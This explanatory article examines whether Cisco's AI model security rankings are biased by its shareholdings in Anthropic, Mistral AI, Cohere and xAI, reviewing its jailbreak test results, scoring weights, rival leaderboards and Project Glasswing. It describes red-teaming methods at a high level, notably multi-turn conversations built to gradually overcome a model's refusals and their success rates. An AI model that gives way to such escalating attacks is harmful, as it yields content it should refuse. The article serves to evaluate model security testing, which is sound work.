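Cisco publishes tests of how well AI models resist attack and encourages customers to use the results when choosing a model. Cisco has invested in Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and xAI, which make some of the models it tests. That gives Cisco a conflict of interest, although its results so far show little sign of favouritism.

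### Cisco's AI security business

Cisco's main product in this field is AI Defense. It grew out of Cisco's 2024 purchase of Robust Intelligence, according to Misawa's *Security for AI / AI Agent Defense Claw* (2026), a presentation from Cisco's Japanese business. One part of AI Defense sends a model large numbers of hostile requests and records how often they succeed. Another part, the guardrails, checks a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it. Both parts work on other companies' models.

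Cisco says Foundation AI, a research group, does research and builds language models for security teams, so the group mostly makes its own models.

In April 2026 Cisco announced that it would buy Galileo, whose software measures the quality of an AI system's answers and helps developers choose a model. The software has more than 20 ready-made measures and supports models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo*. The deal closed by late July, and Splunk is adding the technology to its monitoring products. Customers run Galileo's tests on their own applications, so Cisco has less room to affect the results than when it runs the tests itself.

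### The argument that Cisco has a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone who is supposed to judge fairly would gain from a particular result. It can exist even if every judgement is fair. Bias means the judgements are skewed, and showing bias requires evidence from the results.

The argument that Cisco has a conflict goes like this:

1. Cisco publishes comparisons of how secure different AI models are.
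2. It owns shares in some of the companies that make them.
3. The shares are worth enough to matter to Cisco.
4. This could influence the people who run the tests.

Journalists who covered Cisco's tests do not appear to have made this argument. Ortiz (2026), in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, praised Cisco's ranking for its "emphasis on limiting bias" and did not mention the shares.

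Nobody disputes that Cisco publishes the comparisons and owns the shares. The comparisons are meant to influence what people buy. In an interview reposted on longform.social, Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, advises security teams to use them to choose models and not to take vendors' safety claims at face value.

Cisco's shares in these companies may not be worth enough to influence its judgment. Cisco made large gains on its investments in fiscal 2026, but a security test could change the value of its holdings only slightly. Even if Cisco owned as much as 0.2% of Anthropic, and good test results raised Anthropic's value by 1%, Cisco would gain only about $19 million at the May 2026 valuation. It would lose about the same amount in revenue if doubts about its honesty reduced its yearly security sales by 0.25%.

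The researchers work in Cisco's AI software business, while Idemoto runs the venture arm separately. There is no public evidence that anyone has pressed the researchers to change a result. But they choose which models to include, which requests to send and how to combine the scores, and any of these choices could help one developer even if no one falsified results. Their requests come from a private collection, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests exactly.

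The conflict is therefore real, but the shares probably create only a weak incentive. The usual remedy is disclosure. Medical journals, for example, ask researchers to declare any shares they own in a company whose drug they are testing. Cisco did not mention its stakes in either of the two studies described below, or when it announced its ranking. In that announcement, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley promised "Fair, Unbiased Testing", meaning that they had tested every model without added guardrails. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't address Cisco's stakes. Cisco had already made its investments public, but few people reading a test result would think to look them up.

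Cisco has a stronger incentive to make all models look insecure than to favour those from companies it part-owns, because it sells protection for AI models. Its researchers wrote openly in 2025 that their findings were meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". In 2026 they concluded that protection had to come from outside the model, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the findings would inform Cisco's AI Defense product. The conclusion may well be right, since every model they tested failed some of the time. But Cisco's incentive to exaggerate weaknesses also applies to models from companies it part-owns, so it counteracts any bias in their favour.

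### How the part-owned companies scored

Cisco has published three comparisons of model security that include models from companies it part-owns. In each, the researchers tested models with single hostile requests and with longer conversations meant to gradually overcome the model's refusals. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced something it should have refused.

The earliest, from November 2025, is *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). It tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single requests and held 499 conversations in all. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, acted as the attacker and judged whether each attack had worked.

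In March 2026 Cisco launched the LLM Security Leaderboard, a public ranking. A model's score is the average of the percentage of single-request attacks it resisted and the percentage of conversational attacks it resisted. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.8% of the single-request attacks and 88.8% of the conversational ones, so it scored 93.3, according to Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*.

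Two months later, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reported on 15 closed models, which people can use only through an online service. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single requests and made 6,986 conversational attacks across the group.

| Comparison | Models | Results for companies Cisco part-owns | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | 8 | Mistral AI: 93% of conversational attacks succeeded, the worst result | Google's Gemma 3 had the best result, at 26% |
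| Cisco's ranking at launch, March 2026 | At least 20 | Anthropic: eight of the top ten places. Mistral AI: the last two places. Cohere and xAI: in the bottom ten | OpenAI took the other two top-ten places |
| Conley and Chang, May 2026 | 15 | Anthropic: 11% to 16% of conversational attacks succeeded. xAI: 43% and 88%, the latter being the worst result | Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the best result, at 8% |

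Mistral Large 2, Mistral AI's model in the 2025 study, also did worst on single requests, 22% of which succeeded, compared with an average of 13%. Mistral AI acknowledges that the model has no moderation mechanism, and Chang and colleagues thought this probably explained its weakness in conversations.

The comparison was rather uneven, though. Mistral Large 2 was more than a year old. The Gemma model was very small by current standards, so it may have passed some tests only because it couldn't produce anything harmful. And if the researchers divided the conversations evenly, each model had only about 62, which is too few to be confident that Mistral Large 2, at 93%, was worse than Meta's Llama 3.3, at 87%.

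### Whether the results show favouritism

If Cisco favoured the companies it part-owns, their models should score better than they deserve. Mistral AI's result makes such favouritism less likely. Researchers who wanted to help the company could have left out an old model with no moderation, or tested a different one. They also can't have understated the attack success rate by much, because they reported 93% and the maximum is 100%.

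But that doesn't rule out favouritism towards Anthropic. Anthropic's value has risen so much that Cisco's stake in it may be worth more than its stakes in Mistral AI and Cohere combined. Researchers who wanted to protect only the most valuable holding could put Anthropic at the top and rank the others on their results. An honest test might well produce the same ranking, so the ranking alone can't show whether they favoured Anthropic.

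Other companies' tests are more useful here. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that CalypsoAI, a security company, ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first among a dozen models in February 2025, the month before the funding round in which Cisco invested in Anthropic. In early March, the British testing firm Holistic AI gave the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet a perfect score, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025). F5, which competes with Cisco in security, now publishes the index that CalypsoAI started. Claude Fable 5 was first in the August 2026 edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), and Claude models took the top two places in a later edition.

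These companies also sell AI security, so they share Cisco's incentive to make models in general look weak. That incentive would not explain why they all rate Anthropic's models so highly.

Cisco's method of combining scores doesn't explain Anthropic's lead either. Conley and Chang argue that conversations matter most because that is how real attackers work, and by that measure Amazon's Nova 2 Lite beat every Claude model. However, it gave way to 34% of single requests, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. If single requests count for a share *w* of the total, the scores are:

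Claude Opus 4.5: 97.8*w* + 88.8(1 − *w*)

Nova 2 Lite: 66.0*w* + 92.1(1 − *w*)

Claude is ahead when *w* is above about 9%. Cisco uses 50%, so it could have chosen very different weights and still put Claude first. No other model in the study beat Claude Opus 4.5 on either test.

The number of Anthropic models in the top ten is less informative, because it partly depends on how many Cisco tested. The May study included five models from Anthropic and only one from Google. Cisco's ranking also changes quickly. Soon after the launch, Shvartsman counted seven Claude models in the top ten, with newer OpenAI models in seventh and eighth place.

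Cisco has also been willing to publicise Anthropic's mistakes. It reported a security flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and published an account of the flaw after Anthropic changed the product.

This evidence suggests that Anthropic earned its high scores. Ownership could matter more when two developers are almost level, because a small choice about the test might then decide which ranks first. In such cases, customers would benefit from checking a ranking by an organization with less commercial interest in the result. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched one in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models.

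### The case for working closely with developers

Arguably, Cisco's closeness to AI developers improves its security work. A security company that works with a developer may get to use new models before the public does, and it knows whom to contact when it finds a flaw.

Project Glasswing is the best example. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to organisations that could use it for defence, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cisco was one of 11 launch partners. Anthony Grieco, its chief security and trust officer, wrote on Cisco's blog that the company had already been testing its own products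 with the model, and called the findings "illuminating".

Cisco didn't need its shares to get this access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to all the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The partners included the nonprofit Linux Foundation and Palo Alto Networks, a Cisco competitor with no known stake in Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and some other partners were investors in Anthropic, but they also run or supply much of the world's computing. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it chose partners because a successful attack on their code could do catastrophic harm. Some partners may have had more help from Anthropic's engineers than others, but the published terms make no such distinction.

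By May, Palo Alto Networks was using Mythos alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and reported that about 30% of the flaws the models flagged were false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Cisco also had GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to its *Shields up*, though it had no known stake in OpenAI. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

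Cisco has played down the importance of any one model. In June it reported that it had scanned 1.8 billion lines of its own code with six leading models and that under 3% of the findings were false alarms. It gave most of the credit to its own method for directing the models and checking their work. Techzine's *Post-Mythos security is still very much pre-Mythos security* also noted that the new models were not solely responsible for the result. The flyingpenguin blog post *Cisco's Mythos Post Throws Anthropic Under the Bus* was much harsher. It pointed out that people had filtered the findings before Cisco counted the false alarms, and that Cisco had not published separate results for each model. Those results would have been useful to customers, but also another comparison involving a company that Cisco part-owns.

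Close cooperation is more useful for finding and fixing flaws than for ranking models. In the 2025 study, Cisco's researchers tested the models without any private information about how they worked.

Cooperation could make a tester less independent, because a company that wants early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the model's developer. This may be a stronger influence than a small shareholding. Still, seven weeks after Glasswing began, Conley and Chang reported that every Claude model they tested had exploitable weaknesses. They also wrote that Anthropic's public risk reports lacked the detailed safety data they considered necessary.

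### How Mythos helps Cisco sell equipment

Mythos has given Cisco another interest in Anthropic's work. If AI makes it easier to find flaws in old network equipment, customers have more reason to replace it. *Cisco Q4 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Robbins listed security updates prompted by Mythos among the reasons to expect lasting demand for Cisco's equipment. He said that customers increasingly saw spending to prepare for AI, Mythos and quantum computing as "not optional". He added that much of this spending appears in Cisco's results as new network equipment, though customers may think of it as security spending.

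Cisco would have this interest even if it sold all its Anthropic shares or if OpenAI had built the model. The interest could also be much larger than the one its shares create. An extra 1% of networking revenue would bring in about $350 million a year, roughly 18 times what Cisco would gain from a 1% rise in Anthropic's value under the earlier assumption.

Cisco therefore benefits when customers believe models like Mythos are dangerous. It has used that message in its marketing, including *Glasswing*, a May broadcast subtitled "Mythos demands a new model for infrastructure". Anthropic benefits too, because the message makes its model sound impressive. ITPro's *Project Glasswing* described the participation of Cisco and other large companies as a "huge vote of confidence in Anthropic".

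The warning may still be correct. Manufacturers eventually stop issuing security updates for old equipment, and using it after that was risky long before Mythos. Customers don't have to rely on Cisco's view of the threat to check whether a device still receives updates. It is harder to judge whether a device that is still updated needs replacing early, and Cisco's advice on that question deserves more scepticism.

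So far, the effect on sales seems modest. Robbins said in August that Cisco had not yet seen "a massive amount of impact" from Mythos, though more customers had started discussing replacing equipment. In a July survey by the investment firm KeyBanc, one fifth of chief information officers said that concerns about Mythos had increased their security spending, mostly on services and labour. Cisco's networking revenue grew 43% in the October quarter, while its security revenue grew only 7% (Narcisi, 2026, *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle'*). That fits Robbins's description of security spending that shows up as network equipment, but Cisco attributed the networking growth to both AI data centres and replacements and did not say how much came from each.
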